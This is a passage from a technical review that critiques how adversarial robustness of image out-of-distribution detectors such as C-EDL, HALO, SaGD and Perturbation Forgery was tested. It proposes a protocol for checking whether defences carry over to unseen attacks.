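Scaling the evidence $\alpha_k - 1$ and adding the 1 back would avoid these problems. The example would become (7.99, 1, 1), with no negative belief masses, an uncertainty of 0.30 and an entropy of −2.62. C-EDL did well on average under differential entropy, so the problems can't have cancelled its benefits overall. Still, anyone reusing the method should check how the released code treats parameters below 1.

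Barker and colleagues offer a proof that the conflict score $C$ stays between 0 and 1 and never falls as either kind of conflict grows, provided $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. They assume that a class's standard deviation can't exceed its mean, but it can. Suppose five copies of an image each give a parameter of 100 to a different one of five classes, and 1 to the rest. The copies disagree completely, yet $C_{\text{intra}}$ is 1.90 and the squared penalty brings $C$ down to 0.09, so the parameters shrink by only 9%. Such extreme disagreement may be rare, but the proof doesn't cover it.

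### The design of the test

Barker and colleagues used six pairs of data sets and ran every experiment ten times. They compared C-EDL with EDL itself, PostNet, and five variants of EDL. Of these variants, S-EDL smooths the network's predictions over small changes to the input, R-EDL relaxes some of EDL's assumptions, and DA-EDL accounts for how densely the training data surround an input.

They also tested partial versions of their own defence. One averages the transformed copies but leaves out the conflict adjustment. Others replace the transformations with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass.

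The table compares EDL with the full version of C-EDL under L2 PGD. Each figure is the percentage of images accepted, averaged over the ten runs.

| ID data → OOD data | ID: EDL | ID: C-EDL | Plain OOD: EDL | Plain OOD: C-EDL | Attacked: EDL | Attacked: C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 96.61 | 94.18 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 52.21 | 15.51 |
| MNIST → KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 95.42 | 92.42 | 3.23 | 1.90 | 20.88 | 3.01 |
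| MNIST → EMNIST (letters and digits) | 92.73 | 89.89 | 10.74 | 8.93 | 7.81 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 67.34 | 54.70 | 10.91 | 4.69 | 20.00 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 63.33 | 53.18 | 17.24 | 9.61 | 14.02 | 3.17 |
| Oxford Flowers → Deep Weeds | 63.67 | 47.50 | 8.87 | 1.78 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

C-EDL accepted fewer attacked images than EDL in every pair. On clothing, the difference was 36.7 points. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so random variation between training runs can't explain it.

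The result also holds for other ways of scoring uncertainty. With total evidence as the score, EDL accepted 43.41% of attacked clothing images and C-EDL accepted 14.28%. With mutual information, another measure of uncertainty computed from the Dirichlet distribution, the figures were 49.13% and 17.62%.

The choice of thresholds is less realistic. Barker and colleagues calculated an optimal threshold from the validation images for each pair of data sets. EDL's coverage of the same digits was 96.61% with clothing as the OOD data and 92.73% with EMNIST, which suggests that the threshold depended on the OOD images. An operator usually wouldn't have those images in advance. The thresholds also left the methods with different ID coverage.

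The EMNIST pair is also flawed because ten of EMNIST's 47 classes are digits. The classifier was trained to recognize digits, but the test counts it as a mistake when the detector accepts them.

### Three attacks at three sizes

The perturbation size varied only in the clothing test. The published figures for that test start at a size of 0.1, so the table also includes the coverage without an attack, taken from the main results. All values are percentages of clothing pictures accepted.

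| Attack | Detector | No attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD | EDL | 2.52 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 52.21 |
| L2 PGD | DA-EDL | 2.98 | 5.69 | 2.55 | 28.74 |
| L2 PGD | C-EDL | 2.00 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 15.51 |
| FGSM | EDL | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.10 | 4.36 |
| FGSM | DA-EDL | 2.98 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 1.38 |
| FGSM | C-EDL | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | EDL | 2.52 | 1.72 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
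| Salt-and-pepper noise | DA-EDL | 2.98 | 1.95 | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | C-EDL | 2.00 | 1.53 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The preprint's text gives "nearly 70%" for EDL under PGD at 1.0, but the table and the conference slides give 52.21%, and no method in the table reaches 70%. The statement that C-EDL stays below 20% agrees with the table.

C-EDL had lower coverage than the seven other methods in eight of the nine combinations of attack and size. Barker and colleagues conclude that it had the lowest coverage in all nine, but under PGD at 0.1, R-EDL accepted 0.94% and C-EDL 1.04%, a negligible difference. The dropout version of C-EDL had lower coverage than the main version in three combinations.

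Almost all the evidence of robustness comes from a single column, PGD at 1.0. Coverage jumps between 0.5 and 1.0 for both C-EDL and EDL, and the test includes no sizes in between. If an operator could tolerate up to 10% coverage, both detectors would break in that interval, and we couldn't tell from the test which broke first. C-EDL's curve is also steepest where the test ends. It might level off just above 1.0, or C-EDL might fail as badly as EDL at 1.5.

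AUROC would have hidden most of the problem. In their conference slides, Barker and colleagues report AUROCs of 96.59% for EDL and 98.30% for C-EDL in separating digits from attacked clothing. EDL's figure looks excellent, even though the detector accepted more than half of the attacked clothing.

### Why small amounts of noise get more images accepted

Under salt-and-pepper noise, every method has its highest coverage at the smallest perturbation size. Barker and colleagues say the comparison methods perform poorly there because small perturbations made without gradients are harder to detect than large ones.

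A simpler explanation is that light noise barely changes the shoe, so coverage stays close to its unattacked level, and heavier noise makes the picture look less like a digit. EDL accepted 1.72% of the clothing at the smallest noise size, down from 2.52% without noise, so the noise wasn't fooling it.

C-EDL's 1.53% is only 0.19 points lower than EDL's 1.72%. The table gives a spread of ±0.00 for both, which can't be a percentage rounded to two decimal places, because sampling 8,000 test images would alone produce an error of about 0.14 points. The spreads for noise may be fractions rather than percentages, in which case ±0.00 could be a spread of up to half a point.

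The sizes are hard to compare because the table gives a norm only for PGD. If FGSM used L-infinity, a size of 1.0 could turn every pixel black or white. If the noise size is the share of pixels corrupted, 1.0 leaves nothing of the original shoe. Rejecting such images is correct but easy, and is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. The test does show that C-EDL doesn't start accepting clothing images when noise corrupts them, which is useful for a system with a faulty camera.

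### Did PGD try to get the images accepted?

The PGD results fail the comparison with unattacked images because C-EDL accepted attacked images less often than unattacked ones. At 0.5, it accepted 0.33% of attacked clothing images and 2.00% of unattacked ones. On SVHN, it accepted 1.25% of attacked images and 4.69% of unattacked ones.

C-EDL's published coverage is lower on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Different starting inputs would explain this, but a figure in the preprint shows the total evidence for a FashionMNIST picture rising as L2 PGD gets stronger, and its caption calls the picture an attacked OOD input. If the other pairs followed the same procedure, the published coverage isn't the worst case even within the attack's own limits. Counting unaltered images as possible attacks would raise C-EDL's coverage from 1.25% to at least 4.69% on SVHN, and from 3.17% to at least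 9.61% on CIFAR-100.

EDL has the same problem as C-EDL on EMNIST and CIFAR-100. On EMNIST, corrected coverage would be at least 10.74% for EDL and at least 8.93% for C-EDL. These lower bounds are much closer together than the published figures of 7.81% for EDL and 1.41% for C-EDL.

The average scores offer a clue to what went wrong. The preprint reports each average minus the threshold, so a negative value means that the detector would reject an image with that score.

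| OOD data | EDL, plain | EDL, attacked | C-EDL, plain | C-EDL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | −12.46 | −2.89 | −13.35 | −5.50 |
| EMNIST | −8.69 | −5.70 | −10.44 | −9.13 |
| SVHN | −4.88 | −3.03 | −7.81 | −7.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | −4.82 | −3.93 | −7.80 | −8.25 |

On EMNIST, the attack moved EDL's average score three points closer to acceptance, yet EDL accepted fewer images. The attack must have raised the scores of many rejected images while lowering those of some accepted ones. An attack on the classifier's label could do this. If the network confidently classifies an image as a seven, pushing it away from seven lowers the evidence at first, whereas an image with little evidence for any digit can only gain evidence.

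Such an attack would also fit the clothing results, where coverage falls at small perturbation sizes and rises sharply at 1.0, once the perturbation is large enough to build up evidence for another digit. Other faults could produce the same pattern. For example, an attack could follow the right score but overshoot and return its last image instead of its best. The released code should show which function the attack maximized.

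The code should also show whether the gradients passed through C-EDL's transformations. On SVHN, the attack raised EDL's average score by 1.85 but C-EDL's by only 0.03, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered C-EDL's average score. We would expect this if the attack targeted only the network and C-EDL then scored the finished images. It could also happen if the attack targeted C-EDL but had trouble with its random transformations. Either way, an adaptive attack on the complete detector could plausibly do much better.

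### Rotation and shifting do most of the work

Barker and colleagues tested each transformation separately on clothing, with PGD at 1.0. The results are another reason to suspect that the attack didn't account for the transformations.

| How the copies differ | Digits accepted by C-EDL (%) | Attacked clothing accepted by C-EDL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise (0.010) | 96.46 | 42.20 |
| Shift of up to 2 pixels | 91.80 | 8.87 |
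| Rotation of up to 5 degrees | 95.72 | 18.55 |
| Rotation of up to 15 degrees | 94.28 | 4.07 |
| Rotation (15 degrees), shift and noise together | 94.18 | 15.51 |

A PGD perturbation works by changing particular pixels in particular directions. Rotating or shifting the image moves those changes relative to what the network responds to, so many of them may no longer reinforce each other. Adding slight noise leaves the changes in place, and noisy copies gave much less protection. An attacker who knew about the rotations could use expectation over transformation (EOT) to look for a perturbation that survives them. That perturbation would probably have to be larger, but these results don't show how much larger.

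Rotation alone also did far better than the combination used in the main tests, at almost the same ID coverage, perhaps because the combination includes copies with very little rotation. Barker and colleagues did not choose the best row in this table, 4.07%, as their main result.

The paper describes the conflict adjustment as highly important, beyond the benefit of having several copies. Its results support this for the version with dropout. On clothing, adding the adjustment lowered adversarial coverage from 38.81% to 21.62%, while ID coverage fell by only 1.2 points. For the main version, averaging the transformed copies already brought adversarial coverage down to 16.43%. The adjustment lowered it by another 0.9 points, to 15.51%, which is well within the variation between runs.

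A stronger adjustment didn't consistently help either. Coverage was 12.08% with $\delta = 0.25$, 15.51% with $\delta = 1$ and 10.54% with $\delta = 2$. On this pair, most of the protection seems to come from averaging.

### How much comes from abstaining more?

On MNIST, greater strictness probably explains little of C-EDL's advantage over EDL. With rotations of up to 5 degrees, C-EDL accepted 95.72% of digits, less than a percentage point below EDL, but it cut coverage of attacked clothing from 52.21% to 18.55%. PostNet also accepted fewer digits than EDL (94.72%), yet it accepted more of the attacked clothing (61.14%). Only EDL's scores at a matching threshold would settle the question, but such a small change in strictness seems unlikely to account for a gap this large.

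CIFAR-10 is different. Barker and colleagues call the loss of ID coverage there negligible, but it fell from 67.34% to 54.70%, so the system went from rejecting about a third of ordinary pictures to nearly half. Other methods offer better terms:

| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | ID accepted (%) | Plain OOD accepted (%) | Attacked OOD accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 67.34 | 10.91 | 20.00 |
| S-EDL | 65.57 | 10.40 | 3.32 |
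| Averaged copies, no conflict adjustment | 60.53 | 6.59 | 2.35 |
| C-EDL | 54.70 | 4.69 | 1.25 |

S-EDL removed most of the attack's effect while lowering ID coverage by less than two percentage points. Compared with S-EDL, C-EDL would reject about 21 more attacked house numbers in every 1,000, but it would also refuse to answer on 109 more ordinary pictures in every 1,000. C-EDL rejects more unattacked house numbers too, so an operator who expects mainly unfamiliar pictures rather than attacks might still prefer it. But S-EDL with a stricter threshold might do as well, and the published table doesn't rule that out.

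R-EDL did better than C-EDL on both flowers and attacked weeds. It accepted 64.78% of the flowers and 1.25% of the attacked weeds, while C-EDL accepted 47.50% and 1.93%. However, C-EDL accepted slightly fewer unattacked weeds.

Using more copies also trades ID coverage for robustness. With 50 copies instead of five, C-EDL's adversarial coverage on clothing fell to 4.32% and its ID coverage to 90.79%. Processing the data set took 48.32 seconds, compared with 5.12 seconds for five copies and 1.15 for EDL. Even five copies take more than four times as long as EDL, which may matter on the small devices Barker and colleagues have in mind, although they call the extra time negligible.

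The most informative rerun would use the clothing pictures, because PGD had its clearest effect on them. It would set each method's threshold to accept 95% of held-out digits and attack each detector's own score, using EOT for C-EDL. Perturbation sizes of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would show where each detector fails, and sizes of 1.5 and 2.0 would show whether C-EDL resists larger perturbations or only fails at a larger size than the others. The rerun should also apply the same attack to the version that averages copies without the conflict adjustment, since it may be just as robust.

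## Testing whether a defence carries over to other attacks

Designers usually build a defence with a particular attack in mind. They may train the network on images altered by that attack, or use the attack to choose settings such as the weight of a penalty or the number of noisy copies. If the detector then resists the same attack, the tuning worked. But an attacker can use a different one, so an operator also needs results for attacks that were not used in training or tuning.

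To test whether a defence carries over, an attack must have played no part in choosing the network, as well as being left out of training. Suppose a team trains ten networks, runs five attacks on each and publishes the network that did best overall. The team used all five attacks to choose that network, even if only one of them supplied training images.

An attack with more steps is still the same kind of attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained their detector, HALO, on images attacked with 10 steps of PGD, used the same attack to choose which saved copy of the network to keep, and tested with 40 steps. The 40-step test checks whether the training attack was too weak, but a detector could pass it and still fail against a different kind of attack.

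### A table of tuning attacks and test attacks

The clearest way to test this is to tune the same defence several times, each time on a different attack, and then run every attack on every version:

1. Choose attacks from different families, such as L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and a search with salt-and-pepper noise. Fix their sizes in advance, large enough to get many images past the undefended detector.
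2. Build one version of the defence for each attack, using only that attack. Keep the network, the training data and the amount of tuning the same. Keep an undefended version too.
3. Set each version's threshold to accept 95% of the same held-out clean ID images, then freeze it.
4. Run every attack on every version, using OOD images that played no part in the tuning. Each attack should target the score of the version under test, because images made to attack another version would give only a transfer attack.
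5. Record which images get through under which attack, so that the last column can count the images accepted under at least one.

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of clothing images accepted by a digit reader.

| Tuned on | No attack | L-infinity PGD | L2 PGD | Noise search | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 88 | 81 | 34 | 93 |
| L-infinity PGD | 5 | **14** | 37 | 41 | 58 |
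| L2 PGD | 5 | 35 | **16** | 22 | 44 |
| Noise search | 4 | 79 | 70 | **9** | 84 |

The bold diagonal shows how well each version resists the attack it was tuned on. All three results look good, and the version tuned on noise looks best, with 9% coverage. But PGD defeats that version on 79% of images, which its designers would have missed if they had tested only with noise.

The other cells show how well each defence carried over to other attacks. Tuning on L-infinity PGD more than halved coverage under L2 PGD, from 81% to 37%, but made the detector slightly worse against noise than it was with no defence. The worst cells in the three tuned rows are 41%, 35% and 79%, so the version tuned on L2 PGD is the safest choice if the attacker may use any one of these attacks. If the attacker can try all of them on each image, the last column matters more. It gives the same ranking here, but could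 give a different one in other tests.

It can help to express each cell as a share of what direct tuning would have achieved. Let $C_{ij}$ be the coverage of the version tuned on attack $i$ when attack $j$ is used, and $C_{0j}$ the coverage of the undefended version. Then

$$T_{ij} = \frac{C_{0j} - C_{ij}}{C_{0j} - C_{jj}}$$

is 1 if tuning on $i$ protects against $j$ as well as tuning on $j$ itself, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it does harm. From L-infinity to L2 PGD it is (81 − 37)/(81 − 16) = 0.68. From noise to L-infinity PGD it is 9/74, or 0.12, and from L-infinity PGD to noise it is −7/25, or −0.28.

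The ratio means little if the test attack barely works on the undefended detector, as with the salt-and-pepper noise in the C-EDL test.

A designer who plans to tune a defence on several families of attack can first leave out one family at a time, tune on the rest, and test on the one left out. The final version can then use every family. The left-out results give a rough idea of how well it might work against a family not used in tuning, though a new attack could differ more from the known families than those differ from each other.

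### When the norm changes

A defence can become more resistant to attacks in one norm by becoming weaker against attacks in another. Take again an all-black image and a linear score whose 784 gradient entries are all 0.01. Suppose that tuning against L-infinity attacks leaves only four pixels that affect the score, each with a gradient entry of 0.5. The table gives the largest rise in score under three limits on the attack.

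| Limit | 784 entries of 0.01 | Four entries of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| L2, 1.0 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Four pixels, black to white | 0.04 | 2.00 |

The tuning cut the effect of the L-infinity attack by almost three quarters, but it made the detector 50 times more vulnerable to an attacker allowed to turn four pixels white. Random noise would rarely turn all four white, so a salt-and-pepper test could easily miss this weakness, which a sparse attack would reveal.

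Real networks aren't linear, and training doesn't have to concentrate the gradient like this. The example shows only that an L-infinity result doesn't rule out that concentration.

### When the attack goes in the other direction

A defence against attacks that raise a detector's score may not protect against attacks that lower it, even under the same norm and perturbation limit. ODIN and PRO have this asymmetry because of how they perturb their inputs, and training can cause a similar one.

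Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrated this with points on a plane instead of images. Two squares contained the ID classes and two others contained OOD training points. An attacker could move any point by up to 1.5 in each coordinate, and the squares were far enough apart for a perfect detector to exist. They trained a small network in four ways: without attacks, with attacks on the ID points, with attacks on the OOD points, and with both. Training on one kind of attack protected the network only against that kind. Training on both produced decision boundaries that no allowed attack could move a point across.

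Their results on photographs support only half of this. The table shows their AUROC averaged over six OOD data sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Method | Images attacked in training | No attack | Score-lowering | Score-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | None | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ATOM | OOD | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 |
| TRADES | ID | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
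| ALOE | ID and OOD | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 |
| HALO | ID and OOD | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 |

ATOM's results fit the plane example. Training on attacked OOD images gave it some protection against score-raising attacks but almost none against score-lowering ones. TRADES trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an ID image and its perturbed copy, and uses no OOD images. Yet it resisted the score-raising attack slightly better than the score-lowering one.

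One explanation is that TRADES made the network's outputs less sensitive to perturbations, including perturbations of images it wasn't trained on. ATOM has a separate OOD output and learned to keep it high on attacked OOD images, which doesn't stop an attacker from raising it on ID images. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

HALO combines the two kinds of training. The network learns to predict the correct label on ID images and to spread its probability evenly on OOD images. A penalty on both discourages the output from changing under attack. A helper term is meant to keep the network from becoming too rigid. It doubles the perturbation on an ID image and trains the network to give the same output that an ordinary classifier gives for the image with the original perturbation.

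The penalty has separate weights for ID and OOD images, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues could tune HALO for one direction and test it in the other. Each figure below is an AUROC averaged over the six OOD data sets and three training runs.

| HALO's weights tuned for | Score-lowering attack | Score-raising attack |
|---|---|---|
| Score-lowering attacks | 77.99 | 80.42 |
| Score-raising attacks | 77.60 | 80.73 |
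| Neither (equal weights) | 77.58 | 80.14 |

Each tuned version does best on its own attack, but by less than half a point. Even that margin may be inflated, because the search for the best weights and the final comparison seem to have used the same OOD data sets. Within the range of weights compared, the balance between the two directions therefore matters little once a network has trained on both.

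### When a detector learns the traces of one attack

An attack can leave a recognisable pattern in the images it alters. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, while PGD moves many pixels by less than $\epsilon$. A network trained on FGSM images could learn to recognise the FGSM pattern without becoming any harder to fool.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* tabulates results for different pairs of training and test attacks. Its defence, SaGD, scores an image by the distance from its internal features to those of nearby training images. Because attacked images tend to make training unstable, SaGD's training favours weights that can change slightly without increasing the loss much. The main version trains on Jitter, an attack on the classifier that rescales the network's outputs and adds random noise to them while searching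 for a perturbation that changes the predicted label.

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD data sets, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. FAB and CW attack the classifier by looking for a small change that alters the label.

| Trained on | No attack | PGD | Jitter | FAB | FGSM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.84 | 73.22 | 73.22 | 72.89 | 75.55 | 71.89 |
| PGD | 86.64 | **95.62** | 94.54 | 88.25 | 20.25 | 86.60 |
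| FAB | 87.00 | 42.72 | 94.23 | **42.92** | 99.46 | 43.79 |
| FGSM | 92.67 | 80.51 | 95.07 | 98.46 | **59.20** | 92.71 |
| CW | 45.44 | 70.24 | 53.60 | 69.69 | 66.71 | **48.77** |
| Jitter (SaGD) | 22.46 | 28.69 | **26.43** | 28.99 | 37.19 | 22.32 |

The network trained on PGD failed against PGD itself, where the diagonal cell is 95.62%, so it had no protection to carry over to other attacks. The PGD row therefore can't support the paper's interpretation that training on PGD gives strong robustness to one type of attack but doesn't generalise.

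Its 20.25% under FGSM is also odd, because the same network accepted 86.64% of unattacked OOD images, and an attack shouldn't make a detector more than four times better. The attacks altered both ID and OOD images, so the network may have separated the two groups by differences in the patterns FGSM left on them. The versions trained on FAB and FGSM were also nearly useless without an attack, so these rows look more like failed training than limited transfer.

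Results were much better when Jitter supplied the training images. FPR95 was 26.43% under Jitter itself and between 22.32% and 37.19% under the other four attacks. Under AutoAttack it was 32.18%. But the paper describes Jitter's ability to generalise as an empirical finding. If the designers chose Jitter because it did best in a comparison like this one, their choice depended on results from the other four attacks, so those attacks weren't truly unseen.

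The attacks may also have been too weak. They come from a library of attacks on classifiers, and the paper doesn't describe one aimed at the distance that SaGD uses as its score. An effective attack on the detector should raise FPR95 above its value on unattacked images, but with CIFAR-100 as ID data, FPR95 was 50.89% without an attack and 48.31% under PGD. None of the tests used sparse changes or salt-and-pepper noise. The results suggest that training on Jitter helps against other attacks that try to change the classifier's label, but they don't show that an adaptive attack on the score would fail.

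Traces matter even more for detectors built to recognise attacked images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared several of these in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, using ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. One of them, EPSAD, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to judge how natural an image looks. Its AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones was 99.89% against PGD but 15.07% against Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to make the altered image look natural. EPSAD therefore usually rated the Diff-PGD images as more natural than the clean ones, probably because the attack had removed the signs that EPSAD relied on.

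### When the threshold was fitted to known attacks

An operator might leave the network unchanged and set the threshold based on known attacks. Suppose clothing images attacked with PGD reach a total evidence of 8, so the operator raises the threshold from 6 to 8.5. The system now rejects those images, but it also rejects more genuine digits and still accepts images from another attack that reaches 9.

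A fitted threshold would seem to show no benefit in the table of tuning and test attacks. If two detectors use the same score and accept the same share of the same digits, they have the same threshold in practice, whichever attack was used to fit it. The benefit of a fitted threshold therefore comes entirely from rejecting more inputs. It should have its own row, with its actual ID coverage, next to the undefended score at several levels of ID coverage.

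Raising the threshold can't increase adversarial coverage under an attack that simply maximises the score, so it doesn't weaken the detector against other score-raising attacks. However, an operator worried about score-lowering attacks might lower the threshold to keep accepting attacked digits, which would also make it easier for every OOD image, attacked or not, to be accepted.

### Why a smoother score can help against several attacks

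If a score changes only slowly as an image changes, it doesn't matter how an attacker found the perturbation. Suppose that, for every perturbation an attacker could use,

$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| \leq L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

With a Lipschitz constant of $L = 0.5$, an image that scores 3 can't reach a threshold of 6 unless the perturbation has an L2 length of at least 6. On MNIST, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows a length of up to 2.8, and 5% salt-and-pepper noise is usually no longer than about 4.4, so PGD, FGSM and the noise would all fail to reach the threshold. Making the bound hold for every perturbation is difficult because training can only try a few.

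*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) built a similar idea into an evidential network. It studied selective classification, in which a classifier abstains on ID images it might get wrong, so its results don't cover OOD inputs. During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, $\eta_k = \log \alpha_k$, and a penalty then reduces the difference between the clean and attacked values.

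They proved a simple consequence. If no $\eta_k$ changes by more than $\rho$, then the strength $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$ satisfies

$$e^{-\rho} \leq \frac{S'}{S} \leq e^{\rho},$$

where $S'$ is the strength after the perturbation. The reason is that every $\alpha_k$ grows or shrinks by a factor of at most $e^\rho$, so their sum does too.

For the picture of a shoe in the three-digit example, $S$ was 6, and the system accepted an image when $S$ reached 9. With $\rho = 0.2$, an attack could raise $S$ to at most $6 \times 1.22 = 7.3$, so the system would still abstain. The system could accept the image only if $\rho$ were at least $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. This result holds for any attack, but only if the bound on $\rho$ also holds for that attack. Training on PGD makes the changes smaller for the perturbations that PGD finds, but it doesn't guarantee smaller changes for other attacks, such as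 the one that uses four white pixels.

Sournac and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with longer runs of PGD and with AutoAttack, using perturbations of up to 8/255. Their main measure, AUGRC, is roughly the share of images that the system accepts and misclassifies, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table shows the average of the results for clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. IKL-AT is an earlier form of adversarial training.

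| Norm | Accuracy: IKL-AT | Accuracy: evidential | AUGRC: IKL-AT | AUGRC: evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 69.89 | 71.83 | 7.99 | 6.52 |
| L2 | 81.37 | 82.96 | 3.56 | 2.49 |

The evidential method was better on every measure, but this may not show that the defence transfers between norms. The comparison keeps the type of attack the same across training methods, which suggests that the L2 figures come from networks trained on L2 attacks. AutoAttack was unseen in that it supplied no training images, and one of its components uses no gradients. But it only tries to change the label. An attack that also tried to make the system accept the wrong answer could cause more undetected errors.

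The choice of training attack made little difference. When Sournac and colleagues replaced the attack on the Dirichlet parameters with an ordinary attack on the label, average accuracy went from 71.51% to 71.26% and AUGRC from 6.67 to 6.38. This fits the idea that the penalty on changes accounts for most of the defence's effect. They also report that removing the penalty reduced average accuracy to 20.11%, but that comparison is less helpful because the network had failed at ordinary classification too. Even if it had misclassified every attacked image, the average implies an accuracy of only about 40% on clean images.

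Their comparison also shows why a test of transfer should measure abstention as well as accuracy. With the most basic image augmentation, TRADES classified 52.92% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 51.63% for standard adversarial training. But TRADES had a worse AUGRC (12.82 against 12.32, where lower is better), which means its confidence scores were slightly less useful for detecting its mistakes.

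The tests on common image corruptions came closest to testing salt-and-pepper noise. They used CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection whose 15 types of corruption include blur, fog and impulse noise, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. With basic augmentation, the evidential method had an AUGRC of 4.58 on corrupted images, compared with 5.58 for the best earlier method. This average could hide a poor result on impulse noise. The corruptions were also applied once rather than chosen by a search, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a detector could do well on corruptions and badly on adversarial images.

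Lyons Keenan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about OOD inputs. They tested HALO against two attacks it wasn't trained on. One used PGD images made to attack ATD, a rival defence. The other was a version of Square Attack, a query-based random search, with 1,000 iterations per attack. The table gives AUROC for score-raising attacks, with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| OOD data | No attack | PGD on HALO | PGD images from ATD | Square Attack |
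|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.71 | 67.93 | 78.34 | 78.39 |
| SVHN | 95.03 | 81.66 | 90.40 | 89.70 |

Both unseen attacks did less damage than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking but weaker evidence that the defence transfers. The images from ATD were still generated with PGD, and there is no result for an undefended detector under Square Attack, so we can't tell how much of Square Attack's failure was due to HALO. The tests didn't include sparse or salt-and-pepper noise.

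### Training on a wide range of noise

Another way to avoid overfitting to one attack is to vary the noise during training. Wang and colleagues did this with Perturbation Forgery, which trains a network to tell clean images from attacked ones. The network isn't an OOD detector, because it should flag a perturbed picture of a dog even if the classifier was trained on dogs, and it isn't trained to reject unaltered pictures of unfamiliar things.

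The method starts with FGSM and makes its noise more varied:

1. Run FGSM on 1,000 images and subtract the originals, leaving only the noise.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the noise, with a mean for every pixel and a covariance matrix that records how pixels vary together.
3. For each training batch, shift the mean and covariance at random and draw new noise from the result.
4. Restrict the noise to selected pixels, mostly along edges in the parts of the image that attract attention or influence the classifier.
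5. Add the noise to half the batch and train the network to separate the two halves.

The detector is trained on forged noise, without any images from the attacks used to test it. On ImageNet100, with perturbations limited to 4/255, it had an AUROC of 99.12% against PGD and 99.41% against AutoAttack. Attacks that use image generators were harder to detect, particularly those based on diffusion models. The table includes a version without the edge filter, in which the noise covers more pixels.

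| Attack | Type of generator | Full method | Without the edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | GAN | 98.78 | 98.68 |
| TTP | GAN | 96.78 | 72.35 |
| M3D | GAN | 93.64 | 69.84 |
| Diff-Attack | Diffusion | 92.23 | 52.31 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion | 92.23 | 55.47 |

For four of these attacks, the detector needed training examples with noise concentrated in small areas, as well as examples with noise varied across the whole image. Wang and colleagues added the concentrated noise because they knew that generators tend to produce it, so these attacks influenced the design even though they supplied no training images.

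The detector also reached 99.99% against stickers, glasses and masks designed to fool face recognition. Of the attacks tested, these are the closest to sparse attacks, since they make large changes to a small part of the image. But a pair of glasses covers a connected area. The tests didn't include salt-and-pepper noise, which changes isolated pixels, or a sparse attack on individual pixels.

An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), starts the method from different attacks and tests each resulting detector on the others, in a table close to the one recommended above. On CIFAR-10, AUROC stayed above 99% throughout, so the method doesn't seem to depend on starting with FGSM. It did need enough noise to learn from, as AUROC against PGD rose from 82.78% with 100 sample images to 98.66% with 500 and 99.65% with 1,000.

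In most of these tests, the attacker knew about the classifier but not the detector. When Wang and colleagues attacked both on CIFAR-10, AUROC under PGD was 91.68%. That is still high, but they tried only one weight for balancing the attack on the classifier against the attack on the detector, and earlier tests of another detector showed that this weight can matter a lot. AUROC also doesn't show how many attacked images the detector would accept at a fixed threshold.

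The paper's theory offers limited support for broader claims that the defence carries over to other attacks. The paper argues that the noise distributions of different attacks are close together, so random variations around one can cover the rest. However, its theorem applies only to attacks with the same norm. Even for these attacks, two distributions count as "close" if the distance between them is finite, which would be true of almost any pair. The experiments are more convincing and cover a wide range of attacks, but not every kind.

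### What a defence costs when there is no attack

A defence that carries over to many attacks may still be a poor choice if it makes the detector worse on ordinary inputs. Comparing outlier exposure with ALOE gives a fairly clean estimate of this loss, because both train on ID images and extra OOD images with nearly the same objective, but ALOE attacks the images with PGD first. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, average AUROC without an attack was 96.6% for outlier exposure and 76.5% for ALOE. Training on PGD therefore lowered AUROC by about 20 points without an attack, but raised it from 1.0% to 59.0% under a score-raising attack.

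HALO reduced the loss in ordinary detection to about five points, so a loss as large as ALOE's isn't inevitable. But the loss was larger on a harder task, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. HALO's average AUROC across five OOD data sets was 77.6% without an attack, about ten points below outlier exposure, and 52.3% under the score-raising attack, only slightly better than guessing.

Training with a stronger robustness penalty doesn't always make a detector more robust. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues doubled HALO's penalty from 3 to 6, the detector did better when they attacked both ID and OOD images, but worse when they attacked only one of the two. They suggest this is because the stronger penalty had already lowered its performance without an attack.

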